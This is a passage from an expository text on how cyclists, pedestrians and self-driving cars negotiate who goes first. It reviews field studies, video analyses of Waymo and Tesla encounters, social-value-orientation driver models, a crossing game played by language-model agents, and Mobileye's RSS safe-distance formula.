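The Norwegian studies mostly record who went first. Al-Taie, Abdrabou and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it Real*, studied how cyclists and drivers settled this in Glasgow, a city with few dedicated cycle routes. An observer watched one site for each of five kinds of encounter, for two hours in the morning rush and two in the evening, and noted whether the cyclist and the nearest driver interacted and, if so, which signals each used. Of 414 encounters, 231 (56%) led to an interaction.

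| Encounter | Number | Interacted | Typical of cyclists | Typical of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 124 | 25% | Arm signals, head turns | Held their speed |
| Junction without lights | 120 | 68% | Gestures, facial expressions, voice; stopped or sped up | Gestures and other social signals; stopped or sped up |
| Roundabout | 52 | 75% | Arm signals; kept or raised their speed | Turned their heads to the cyclist, indicated, slowed |
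| Cycle lane ending in traffic | 24 | 83% | Often stopped completely | Often held or raised their speed |
| Cyclist changing lanes | 94 | 64% | Arm signals, shoulder checks | Made no gestures; rarely stopped |

Cyclists and drivers interacted least where traffic lights determined who went first. They interacted most where a cycle lane ended and cyclists had to join the cars. Al-Taie and colleagues think the abrupt changes of speed there suggest that neither side was sure how to proceed.

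Communication was most one-sided when cyclists changed lanes. Cyclists signalled with an arm and looked over their shoulders, but no driver responded with a gesture or a nod. One driver flashed the headlights and one used the hazard lights. Otherwise, drivers responded only by changing speed, if they responded at all. An automated vehicle could also change speed in response, which requires no face or hands, but it would have to recognise an outstretched arm and a turned head and infer what the cyclist was about to do.

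The much higher rate of signalling among the Glasgow cyclists is hard to compare with the rate among the pedestrians whom Lee and colleagues observed. The Glasgow observers counted a turn of the head towards the driver as a social signal, and cyclists hold out an arm to indicate a turn, which pedestrians don't need to do. The effects of the five types of encounter are also hard to separate from those of the five places. The roundabout figures come from a single roundabout with a 30 mph limit, observed on summer days. A second observer checked only the site where the cycle lane ended, and agreed closely with the first.

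### How cyclists' needs differ from pedestrians'

Cyclists move faster than pedestrians, so they and drivers have less time to agree on who goes first. Regaining lost speed also takes effort, which gives cyclists a good reason to ride across a zebra crossing rather than stop or walk. A pedestrian usually meets a car at a crossing and sees it from the front, but a cyclist may be beside, ahead of or behind the car while both are moving.

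For the second part of *Keep it Real*, 12 commuters wore eye-tracking glasses on their rides to and from work. The nearly nine hours of video contained 171 encounters with drivers. The researchers counted each time a cyclist's gaze settled on part of a vehicle, a sign or a road marking. When a car overtook, 40% of these looks went to the back of its body. During parking manoeuvres, 58% went to the side. When cyclists met a car head-on in a narrow gap, they looked mostly at its front.

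The cyclists looked at windows and windscreens more where traffic control was weaker. At roundabouts, 25% of their looks were at windows and windscreens, compared with 14% at junctions with lights. They may have been trying to find out what the driver intended, but the eye-tracking glasses can't distinguish this from a glance at the largest pane of glass in view. Some percentages come from very few encounters, including ten at roundabouts and seven in narrow gaps, and all 12 cyclists had ties to the same university.

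Early braking works as a signal only if the other road user can see it. A pedestrian at the kerb can watch a car slow down, but a cyclist about to change lanes can see the car behind only by glancing back. Lights or text on the front of an automated vehicle would have the same weakness. To let the cyclist in, the vehicle therefore has to leave a gap early and keep it open, so that one glance is enough.

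Drivers also have trouble seeing cyclists. At the Oslo junction, drivers turning right out of the side road looked left for cars, while some cyclists came from the right. In 1997, 8 of the 18 such encounters ended in sudden braking or swerving, compared with 4 of the other 36. By 2007, the worst case was a left turn off the main road with a cyclist coming up from behind, because the driver also had to watch the oncoming cars and the queue behind. An automated vehicle with sensors on every side can monitor all directions at once, so it could do better than people here even without any information about local custom.

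### What the traffic code and the recordings each leave out

A driving system trained only on the Norwegian traffic code would predict that a cyclist approaching a zebra crossing will wait, as the law requires, and would hold its speed. Many cyclists would notice that the car isn't slowing and stop. The danger is to those who look too late, or who think the car will probably slow because hundreds of others have. The car can still brake when a cyclist rides out, but braking gently will no longer be enough.

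A system trained only on recordings of Norwegian drivers would slow much more often, and would usually be right to. But it might also slow in places where drivers behind don't expect it, or copy the minority of drivers who kept going. The recordings also wouldn't show whether people yielded out of courtesy or because they misunderstood the law.

A model trained on Phillips and colleagues' video could make its most serious mistake when a cyclist dismounts to cross on foot, because none did so in the 6,444 passes they recorded. The model might treat a person wheeling a bicycle over the crossing as another cyclist, for whom drivers only sometimes stop, even though the law requires the vehicle to stop every time for someone crossing on foot.

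## When self-driving cars misread an offer to go first

Road users constantly offer to let each other go first, and an automated vehicle can miss an offer or make one unintentionally. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied these failures in *The Halting Problem* (2023), using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. Enthusiasts had filmed the cars from the back seat, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The researchers used public video because companies treat their cars' real performance as a trade secret. Choi, in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*, identifies the cars as Waymos and Teslas. The Teslas still needed a human driver, so some of the footage shows driver assistance rather than fully automated driving.

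### A family at the kerb

In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows, and the two adults wave it on. A human driver would probably have accepted by speeding up. The car instead stops next to them for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross, and the car starts moving too. They jump back onto the pavement, and a passenger calls "Sorry, self-driving car!" through the open window.

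The family and the car reached both bad outcomes of the crossing game in one encounter, first when both waited and then when both went. The long stop made the second mistake more likely, because a car that stays put after someone waves it on seems to be insisting that they go first. The family accepted this apparent offer, but the software probably wasn't making one.

Brown's statement that the car "ends up driving into them anyway" overstates what happened, since the family got out of the way. It's hard to tell from the back seat why the car moved when it did. The software may not have recognised the wave, or it may have predicted, after 11 seconds, that people who were standing still would stay there, without accounting for how its own stop affected them. Developers would fix the first fault by training the system to recognise gestures, and the second by improving its predictions of how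 people respond to the car.

Choi describes another clip, in which a self-driving car at an intersection had the right of way but let five other cars go first. According to Brown, the other drivers were slowing to show they would yield, and the software missed what the timing meant.

### A gap that looks like an invitation

An automated vehicle can also send a signal that its designers never intended. *The Social Life of Autonomous Cars* (Brown, 2017) discusses a clip that Chris Urmson, then principal engineer of Google's self-driving car project, showed an audience in 2016. Two Google cars approach an intersection, the second keeping a safe following distance behind the first. A driver in a red car crosses a four-lane highway and wedges into the space between them to reach the left-turn lane. The audience laughed when Urmson asked what the driver could have been thinking.

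Brown suggests that the driver may have taken the gap as an offer. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* adds that human drivers don't generally leave such a space when they stop at a red light, so another driver could easily think it was deliberate. Brown concedes that the driver may instead have been forcing a way in, and one clip isn't enough to tell which happened. The Google car responded well, slowing to let the red car in. Still, engineers who think of the gap only as a safety margin are unlikely to ask what it means to other drivers. If a fleet of cars always left large gaps, pedestrians could also find it harder to judge from a gap whether a car is yielding.

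Most of the 93 clips that Brown collected for the 2017 article show Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In one, a Tesla is in the right-hand lane of a busy highway while a pickup truck merges from the right. The Tesla's driver switches on the left turn signal, which tells Autopilot to change lanes when it is safe. A driver in a silver car, coming up from behind in the left lane, stops accelerating to open a space, but Autopilot stays in its lane. The silver car's driver takes this as a refusal and speeds up again. Autopilot then moves over and cuts in front.

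Brown calls this doubly rude because the Tesla seemed to refuse the other driver's offer and then took the space anyway. Moving over a few seconds earlier would have been a normal way to accept. Autopilot rated the later lane change as safe, and it may have been, but the other driver had already withdrawn the offer.

Another clip shows a Google car at a four-way stop, where drivers mostly take turns in order of arrival. The Google car arrives just before a white car on the cross street. It edges forward, as human drivers do to show they are about to go, but not far enough. The other driver reads this as hesitation and goes first. The Google car brakes abruptly, and the driver behind it has to stop quickly too. In other clips, drivers who seem annoyed by the Google car's slowness follow it closely, as if to push it through the intersection.

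### Why keeping clear of obstacles isn't enough

Brown and colleagues argue that road users work out together, turn by turn, who will yield. Each movement responds to the one before it and affects how people will understand the next. When a driver slows, a pedestrian can accept by stepping out or decline by waving the car on, and the driver then has to respond. A system that only avoids obstacles checks whether its path is clear, but it cannot represent that a family at the kerb has declined to cross or that another driver has given up waiting.

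Such a system also tends to treat stopping as a safe default. In the recordings that Brown and colleagues studied, the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping on the road. But other people keep interpreting a car's behaviour after it stops. Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping University who works with Brown, told Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode". If people are making space for a vehicle, Pelikan says, it should be able to accelerate quickly and take the opportunity.

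Engineers often describe yielding in terms of time gaps. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from the University of Michigan's Mcity, describes a "conflict zone" at each intersection, which the yielding vehicle should clear before the next oncoming vehicle arrives. The designer has to choose the smallest gap the vehicle will accept. Mcity considers gaps of 2 and 5 seconds, and asks whether people would find a vehicle too timid if it waited for a 10-second gap.

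A vehicle with a rule like this could miss an offer, as in the following hypothetical case. Suppose it accepts any gap of at least 5 seconds. Another car is 20 metres away and travelling at 5 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds, and the automated vehicle waits. The other driver slows to 2.5 metres per second to let it go. By then the car is 15 metres away and would take 6 seconds to arrive, which is long enough. One second later, the car is 12.5 metres away and the gap has shrunk to 5 seconds. If the software needs two seconds to confirm the gap and start moving, the gap will be too short before the vehicle can go. The other driver sees no response and goes ahead, and the same thing can happen with the next car. A human would probably have treated the slowing as the offer and trusted the other driver to slow further if necessary.

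This is a good argument against planning from distances and speeds at a single moment, but it doesn't show that software can't take turns. Models such as "sequential chicken" already let each side respond to the other's last move, and a prediction program can use everyone's recent speeds, including the vehicle's own.

Brown also argues more broadly that the real world will always produce situations nobody has anticipated. That may be true, but it doesn't explain these clips very well. Families wait at kerbs and drivers make room for each other every day, so developers can collect plenty of examples to learn from.

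### Measuring the same problem

Clips of single encounters can't show whether automated vehicles do worse than human drivers overall. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) compared the two groups using recordings from 12 overhead cameras at four intersections with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. The data contain 28 tracks of automated vehicles, all making left turns. Half cover all four intersections, which suggests the cars were driving around the block.

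One of the main measures is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 12 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 4 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Another is post-encroachment time, which measures how soon one road user passes through a place after another has. For road users who pass within 5 metres of each other, Elayan and Kontar calculate it as the time between their arrivals at the point where their paths come closest.

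| Measure | Automated vehicles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision with people crossing or cycling | Longer | More often near 3 seconds |
| Passes with a post-encroachment time under 5 seconds, per vehicle | More | Fewer |
| Braking during the turn | Smooth, spread along the turn | Harder, often near pedestrians |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead when leaving | Longer | Shorter |
| Pedestrian hesitations found | 9 | 14 |

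The automated vehicles reacted early to people in their path but then passed behind them with a shorter time gap. In 15 cases, they entered a crosswalk while someone was still crossing, though human drivers did this more often. Elayan and Kontar don't report any conflicts resulting from the close passes.

Elayan and Kontar looked for pedestrians who hesitated, meaning that they slowed down and then sped up again while a turning vehicle was within 15 metres. In several cases with automated vehicles, the pedestrian slowed as the vehicle entered the intersection and kept slowing even though the vehicle made no sudden movement. Elayan and Kontar suggest that pedestrians couldn't see the vehicle slowing, so they didn't know it would yield. Human drivers braked more visibly, often near the stop line, which may have reassured pedestrians enough to continue.

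If this is right, a smooth ride for the passenger could make the vehicle harder for a pedestrian to read. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 23 hesitations and a pedestrian can slow down for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. We also can't calculate a rate without knowing how many pedestrians met each type of vehicle, though nine hesitations seems like a lot for so few automated vehicles. The paper is also inconsistent about timing, reporting in one place that automated vehicles generally began slowing earlier and in another that human drivers often did.

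Elayan and Kontar also measured how often an encounter with an automated vehicle combined safety, good interaction and good traffic flow. Safety required a time to collision above 3 seconds and a post-encroachment time above 5 seconds. Good interaction required the pedestrian to keep a steady speed without hesitating. Good traffic flow required the automated vehicle to leave the intersection less than 4 seconds after the vehicle ahead, and the driver behind to change speed no more sharply than the automated vehicle did. Only 1.63% of video frames met all three conditions, and 70.71% met one or none.

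That figure is of little use for comparing automated vehicles with people, because Elayan and Kontar give no equivalent for human drivers. The conditions are also so strict that a vehicle could yield perfectly and still fail because the driver behind it braked too hard.

Measurements of this kind would miss much of what happened to the family at the kerb, including the wave. A search for hesitation might find the moment when the family jumped back, but it would not show that they had offered to let the car go first.

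### Which failures remain

The people who uploaded the YouTube videos chose what to film and post. Enthusiasts may prefer clips that flatter the car, or dramatic mistakes that attract viewers, so the videos can't show how often such failures happen. In the 2017 collection, Autopilot drove without incident most of the time, and only nine videos, totalling 11 minutes, showed Google's cars.

The systems have also changed since then. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars, once known for their caution, had begun driving much more assertively. Some people have the opposite complaint to Brown's. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post, who filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield at a marked crosswalk within a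 week. Fowler would step onto the stripes, look at the car and wait to see if it stopped. Software that relies on movement could mistake that pause for an offer to let the car go first, though a pedestrian has good reason to pause when a car isn't slowing.

Trouble at four-way stops seems to have lasted longer. In February 2026, Brown told Stockholm University that self-driving cars still take a very long time to decide whether to go at these junctions, and that they sometimes start at the same moment as another car and then stop again. Brown had travelled to the United States to film the cars, so this account doesn't depend on what YouTube users chose to upload. But it includes no counts, company names or software versions, so newer systems may do better.

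Stopping in the wrong place has also remained a problem. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reproduces a January 2023 post about six robotaxis from Cruise, owned by General Motors, that sat at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. When a vehicle can't safely continue, it falls back to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", often a stop. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues for rethinking this fallback and cites news coverage of two Waymo cars that stalled near street closures for San Francisco's 2023 Pride parade.

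In December 2025, three Waymo cars got stuck together on a San Francisco street. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a video in which one car, facing uphill, has bumped into another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway. Both have stopped, blocking the third. According to InsideEVs, a follow-up video shows what appears to be a Waymo technician getting into one of the cars and moving it, which gave another enough room to drive on.

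A car that has just hit something has good reason to stop, so this was not necessarily a failure to settle who should go first. But none of the three cars could get the others moving again, whereas human drivers would probably have talked and backed up. Vehicles running the same software may also be prone to deadlock because two that see much the same situation may make the same choice, while the crossing game requires one to go and the other to wait. A company could give its own cars a rule for breaking ties, but that wouldn't help a human driver at a four-way stop who doesn't know the rule.

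## Turning courtesy into numbers

A self-driving car at a four-way stop has to judge whether another driver is slowing to let it go first or only being careful. Some researchers try to improve this judgement by scoring how much each driver cares about other people's delays compared with their own. Psychologists call this weighting social value orientation and express it as an angle.

### The angle

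A driver with a given angle chooses whatever has the highest utility, where

utility = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other person's reward.

At 0°, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the driver cares only about their own reward. At 45° the two weights are equal, and at 90° only the other person's reward counts. A driver with a negative angle prefers the other person to do badly.

Suppose a driver in slow traffic could let a car in from a side road. This would cost the driver 2 seconds and save the other car 6. Compared with closing the gap, letting the car in changes the driver's utility by

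−2 × cos(angle) + 6 × sin(angle).

The result is positive if the angle is above about 18.4°, where its tangent is 2/6. A driver at 10° closes the gap, and a driver at 30° lets the car in. If yielding delayed the driver by 5 seconds instead of 2, the threshold would rise to about 39.8°. A driver at 45° yields whenever it saves the other car more time than the driver loses.

Outside traffic, psychologists measure the angle by asking people to divide money. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a version with six main questions. In one, the choices range from keeping 100 and giving a stranger 50 to keeping 50 and giving the stranger 100. People who score between about −12° and 22° are classified as individualists. Some individualists would therefore let the car in, because they lose so little compared with what the other driver gains.

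People's answers are stable: when 46 people took the questionnaire again a week later, their two angles correlated at 0.915. But the angle predicts behaviour only weakly. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in cooperation. The result also depends on the choice of questionnaire. *How situational affordances help differentiate among prosociality, individualism and competition*, which uses data from 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, reports only moderate agreement between two widely used questionnaires.

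The link between the angle and driving may also vary by place. *Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) compared the angle with self-reported speeding in three parts of Europe. In England's West Midlands, drivers who were more prosocial responded more to traffic and road design. The pattern differed in Athens, and the evidence that the angle mattered was less consistent in Valencia.

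### Estimating the angle from movement

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated the angle from how cars moved, because an automated vehicle can't survey other drivers. For each of a range of possible angles, their software calculates how a nearby driver with that angle would move, then checks which of these paths is closest to the real one. If an oncoming car brakes where a selfish driver would have kept going, the estimated angle rises.

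The software calculates the paths using estimates of what drivers find rewarding, such as making progress, staying comfortable and keeping their distance. Schwarting and colleagues derived these estimates from recordings through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that would make the recorded behaviour the best choice. Since each driver's best move depends on what the others do, the software then looks for a Nash equilibrium among all the cars and uses it as its prediction.

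The researchers tested the method on 92 merges from recordings of congested traffic on US Highway 101. The table shows the squared error in the predicted positions, relative to a method that ignores interaction.

| How the software predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.947 |
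| Each driver has the one angle that fits best over the whole merge | 0.821 |
| Each driver's angle can change during the merge | 0.753 |

Schwarting and colleagues describe the last result as a 25% reduction in error, but that figure is for squared error, which makes the improvement look larger. The typical error in distance fell by about 13%.

The angle could change quickly. In one merge, a driver in the main lane seemed selfish at first and left no room for a merging car. About three seconds later, the driver had dropped back and seemed more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and seemed selfish again.

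This driver's personality probably didn't change twice in a few seconds, since questionnaire answers barely change in a week. The estimate probably describes what the driver is doing at that moment more than their personality. That can still help with prediction, because a driver who has started to drop back will probably continue. But it doesn't explain why the driver yielded, or help much before the driver has started to respond. In a simulated merge, the software's estimate was unreliable until the two cars were close enough to affect each other.

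*SocialTraj* (2025) still uses the angle, building it into a newer kind of prediction model on the assumption that people's social preferences stay fairly consistent over short periods.

### What the angle leaves out

A driver can look courteous just because of where their car is. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) studied nine pairs of people in Delft, the Netherlands. Each person controlled the speed of one car as two lanes merged into one. Neither driver had the right of way, and the cars would collide if both kept their speed. Each pair merged 110 times, from 11 combinations of starting position and speed.

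Ten of these combinations gave one car a lead or a higher speed. In five of them, the same car went first in every trial, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, one car went first in all but one trial, and in the other four, one car went first in a large majority of trials. Differences in courtesy can't explain much when all nine pairs do the same thing. Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against sorting drivers in road recordings into "rude" and "courteous" without accounting for where the cars started. Their simulator was much simpler than a road, though, and people who merge with the same partner 110 times may learn what that partner does.

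The Delft drivers also typically picked a level of braking or acceleration and held it until something made them reconsider, whereas many driver models assume that people keep adjusting their speed to maximise utility. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested a model whose rewards came from inverse reinforcement learning. The model closed in on other cars until the time to collision was much shorter than human drivers would allow.

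Priority rules can also distort the estimate. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) estimated a similar measure of preference for drivers at left turns. Drivers going straight seemed almost selfish when they had the right of way and the turning driver yielded, but they may have cared about the turning driver and expected that driver to wait, as the rule requires. In Pittsburgh, the same estimate could make a newcomer who follows the Driver's Manual look selfish and a local who lets an oncoming driver turn left first look generous, though each is doing what they think is normal.

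In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) similarly object that social norms are hard to separate from "aggressive" or "altruistic" behaviour. They add that the calculation requires knowing what other drivers want. They instead estimate how far each driver departs from their preferred movement to keep everyone safe. This avoids weighing one person's welfare against another's, but it still relies on a guess about what each driver would have done alone, such as keeping a constant speed.

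Even if the software knew what everyone wanted, an angle would record only the ratio between a driver's concern for themselves and their concern for others. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that the angle therefore can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about themselves and little about others, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. The difference matters to other road users because a selfish driver will at least try to avoid a crash.

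Software may not need a model of other people's values to respond to them. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, gave pedestrians a single number for caution, *c*. If a pedestrian would reach the car's path *t* seconds before the car does, the model puts the chance that they cross at

1 / (1 + e^(*c* − *t*)).

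With *c* set to 3, a pedestrian who has 3 seconds to spare crosses half the time, and one who has 5 seconds crosses 88% of the time. In a simulator study with 25 people, a car that used this model generally finished encounters faster than one that ignored the pedestrian's intentions, but with smaller safety margins. On most measures, it was statistically indistinguishable from a car using a simple rule that also considered the pedestrian's intentions.

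### A crossing game for points

A vehicle can't determine how it should behave from an estimate of someone else's angle alone. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to find principles for how to behave in people's behaviour and then build them into AI systems.

Researchers designed a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross. The players use two keys to speed up or slow down, and can't steer, wave or speak. A game lasts about 6 seconds. Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If the players collide, the vehicle's score is −100 and the pedestrian's is −150.

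For example, suppose the vehicle keeps a steady speed while the pedestrian accelerates for one second and crosses first. The pedestrian gets 83 points and the vehicle gets 50, for a total of 133. If both accelerate for a second and the vehicle then brakes for a second to let the pedestrian through, the vehicle gets only 17 and the total falls to 100. A collision gives a total of −250.

Ninety-six people played in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other while the third played a simple robot, and nobody knew who their opponent was. This produced 3,456 games between people, which the researchers sorted by the players' combined score. In the highest-scoring games, one player usually kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In lower-scoring games, both sped up before one gave way, or both sped up and then both braked.

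### Three principles

Yang and colleagues concluded that successful players make the outcome predictable, take complementary roles and recognise who has the advantage.

They measured predictability with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A neural network estimates the probability of each of three outcomes (the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide). The entropy at that moment is

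*h* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃).

If the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, the entropy is about 0.54 bits. If they are 45%, 45% and 10%, it is about 1.37 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. The researchers added up the entropy over time and put the boundary between the best games and the rest at 5.27. A game that stayed at 1.37 bits would cross this boundary after nearly 4 seconds. The 5.27 figure has little meaning outside the game, partly because the researchers smoothed the network's probabilities, which affects the entropy.

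To measure whether the players took complementary roles, they calculated a social value orientation for each player, from 0° (pushing ahead) to 90° (yielding). In good games the two angles soon added up to about 90°, with one player pushing ahead and the other yielding. A sum well below 90° meant both were racing, and a sum well above 90° meant both were holding back.

These angles have even less to do with values than those of Schwarting and colleagues. They depend only on how fast the two players have moved, so a player who slows down out of confusion looks generous. A sum of 90° can also be misleading, because two players who both move at the average speed get about 45° each even if they are about to collide.

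Under the advantage principle, which resembles the first-on rule at Sugden's bridge, a player who starts closer or faster should usually go first. The players' behaviour fits this principle, since the order of crossing shifted with their starting positions and speeds. The Delft results support part of the principle. Drivers there usually went first if they were on course to reach the merge point ahead, but for the same projected lead, the faster car tended to go second. This may be because people paid more attention to who was in front, as the faster car had started further back in most setups.

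Yang and colleagues count the unequal penalties as an advantage too. Because the vehicle is penalized less for a collision, they expect it to be more assertive and the pedestrian more cautious. Players did behave this way, and vehicles went first more often from equal starting positions.

### How well the principles worked

The researchers tested the principles on five large language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are lightweight models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Each model took over from a human player at 6,924 moments in the recorded games and chose a speed every half-second for two seconds. The other player's recorded movement continued unchanged.

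Given only a description of the game, four of the models had a higher risk of collision than the human players. GPT-5.4-Mini had a lower risk, but also went first less often. Asking the models to first predict the other player's next move made little difference. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer but too cautious. Given the three principles, three models had a lower risk of collision than people while going first about as often. Doubao went first more often than people without a higher risk of collision, and GPT-5.4-Mini remained more cautious than people.

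The prompt containing the principles, however, also supplied the entropy and both players' angles for each moment, which the other prompts didn't. It gave the model an instruction at the start on whether to accelerate or keep its speed, and later encouraged it to be assertive as the vehicle and yielding as the pedestrian. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of the principles from that of the extra measurements and advice.

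Language models respond too slowly to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of four prompts. Twenty-four new people then played against these copies. The table shows how much better the three-principles copy did than each alternative.

| Compared with | Combined score of both players | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | Nearly 4 times as high | About 2.5 times as high |
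| Predicting the other player first | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| Two people playing each other | 43% higher | 24% higher |
| Fear of collisions | 12% higher | 11% higher |

People averaged 68 points against the three-principles agent and about 41 against each other. Judging from the percentages, they averaged only about 32 against the agent that predicted their moves, though that agent scored almost as high as the three-principles agent. Predicting someone's moves is evidently not enough to make an agent a good partner, since it can use its predictions to get ahead at that person's expense.

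The 12% advantage over the agent that was only averse to collisions is a fairer measure of what the principles add than the 43% advantage over human pairs, because the same 24 people played both agents, while the human pairs were different people. The 43% advantage is a rise from about 83 to 119 points per game. Since a collision turns a game worth about 120 points into one worth −250, about ten fewer collisions in every hundred games would be enough to explain it. Aversion to collisions alone brought the total to about 106, nearly two-thirds of the way.

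The researchers also tested the principles separately and in combination. Advantage awareness helped least in the replayed games, but it mattered much more when two copies of the same agent played each other. The copies did badly without it. When they had it, the copy in the better position went and the other waited. A rule like this could break ties between robotaxis from the same company.

### Whether imitation can recover a norm

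Yang and colleagues argue that an AI can't learn the logic of human coordination by imitating recorded movement. They trained four networks to copy the human players, one on all the games and the others on different selections of the better ones. The agents then played each other, with 1,000 games for each pairing and assignment of roles. None of the four did as well as the three-principles agent. The network that copied only the best games did worse than the other three, probably because it had never seen players recover from a bad start.

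This shows a weakness of imitation learning, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion. The three-principles agent also learned by imitation. It had the same network design as the agents that copied people, and its only inputs were positions, speeds, timing and its own role, with no entropy or angles. The main difference was that it copied DeepSeek's decisions instead of people's. Imitation can evidently produce good coordination if the examples are good enough.

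The recordings must also have contained the information, because the researchers found their principles there. But the researchers could use the scores to see which games had gone well, whereas the imitating networks learned only to reproduce each decision. This suggests that an agent that copies people also copies their mistakes, unless it has some signal of which behaviour to prefer.

A further experiment used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. One agent got rewards for its own performance in the game, and another also got rewards for predictable outcomes and complementary roles. The estimated collision risk settled at around 15% for the first and 5% for the second. But the second agent also had double the penalty for collision risk and got rewards for the other player's success, so the two principles may explain only part of the difference.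 Both agents started from a network that had learned by copying people, which is another reason to think imitation may be useful here.

### Norms or skill at coordination

The experiment defined good behaviour by score, which is a reasonable measure of coordination but doesn't identify norms well. A norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on what people think others expect of them, and Yang and colleagues didn't report asking players whether someone ought to have yielded or whether they resented those who hadn't. At most, the results suggest that players had similar expectations about what others would do.

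The combined score also doesn't depend on who goes first. Two players who always let the vehicle through would score the same as two who always let the pedestrian through, if their speed changes were equally small. People on a street care a great deal about who goes first. Under the Highway Code, turning drivers should give way to pedestrians, while the game's advantage principle gives the vehicle a reason to press ahead because the pedestrian has more to lose. This principle may describe what often happens in traffic, but many people would object to building it into a car.

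The scoring also discourages some courtesy. Early braking is a useful signal on the street, but players lose points for it in the game, so they have a reason to avoid it. Yang and colleagues paid players according to their final rank, which also gave each player some reason to want the others to do badly.

The players' own scores are another reason to doubt that they shared a norm. In games against each other, members of the best group averaged 64 points and members of the worst averaged 13, though all of them had the same instructions and took part in the same country. Such a large difference would be surprising if everyone had brought the same norm to the game. Some groups may have developed their own convention over their 108 rounds, while others kept colliding.

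Researchers could test this by moving players between groups partway through. If each group had developed its own convention, scores should fall after the move and then recover. Researchers could also ask players after each game whether the other person had behaved properly. They could then repeat the experiment with the larger penalty on the vehicle. If vehicles still usually went first and players still thought they should, the habit would look more like a norm players brought to the game than a response to its scoring.

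## Taking a driving system to a new city or country

Like a player who joins a new group in the Tsinghua experiment, a driving system in a new city may face different customs about who goes first, as well as different signs and road markings. Some developers adapt the system by changing a few numbers in a formula, others train it on local driving, and some researchers have given a language model the local rules.

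### Changing the numbers in a safety formula

Mobileye, an Israeli driver-assistance company, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty to take "reasonable care" when one's actions could harm others. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms that change over time, so RSS expresses one interpretation of the duty in formulas with adjustable numbers.

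The simplest part of RSS gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one ahead in the same lane:

gap = *ut* + ½*at*² + (*u* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *v*² / (2*B*)

The rear car's speed is *u* and the front car's is *v*. The rear car takes time *t* to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* until then. After that, it brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest the front car is expected to brake. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond this way until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it will then never hit the front car, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or roll backwards.

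Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 m before it responds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 m to stop, while the front car stops in 14.1 m. The safe gap is therefore 25.7 m, or about 1.7 seconds at that speed. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 21.3 m to stop after responding, and the safe gap falls to 15.0 m, or 1 second.

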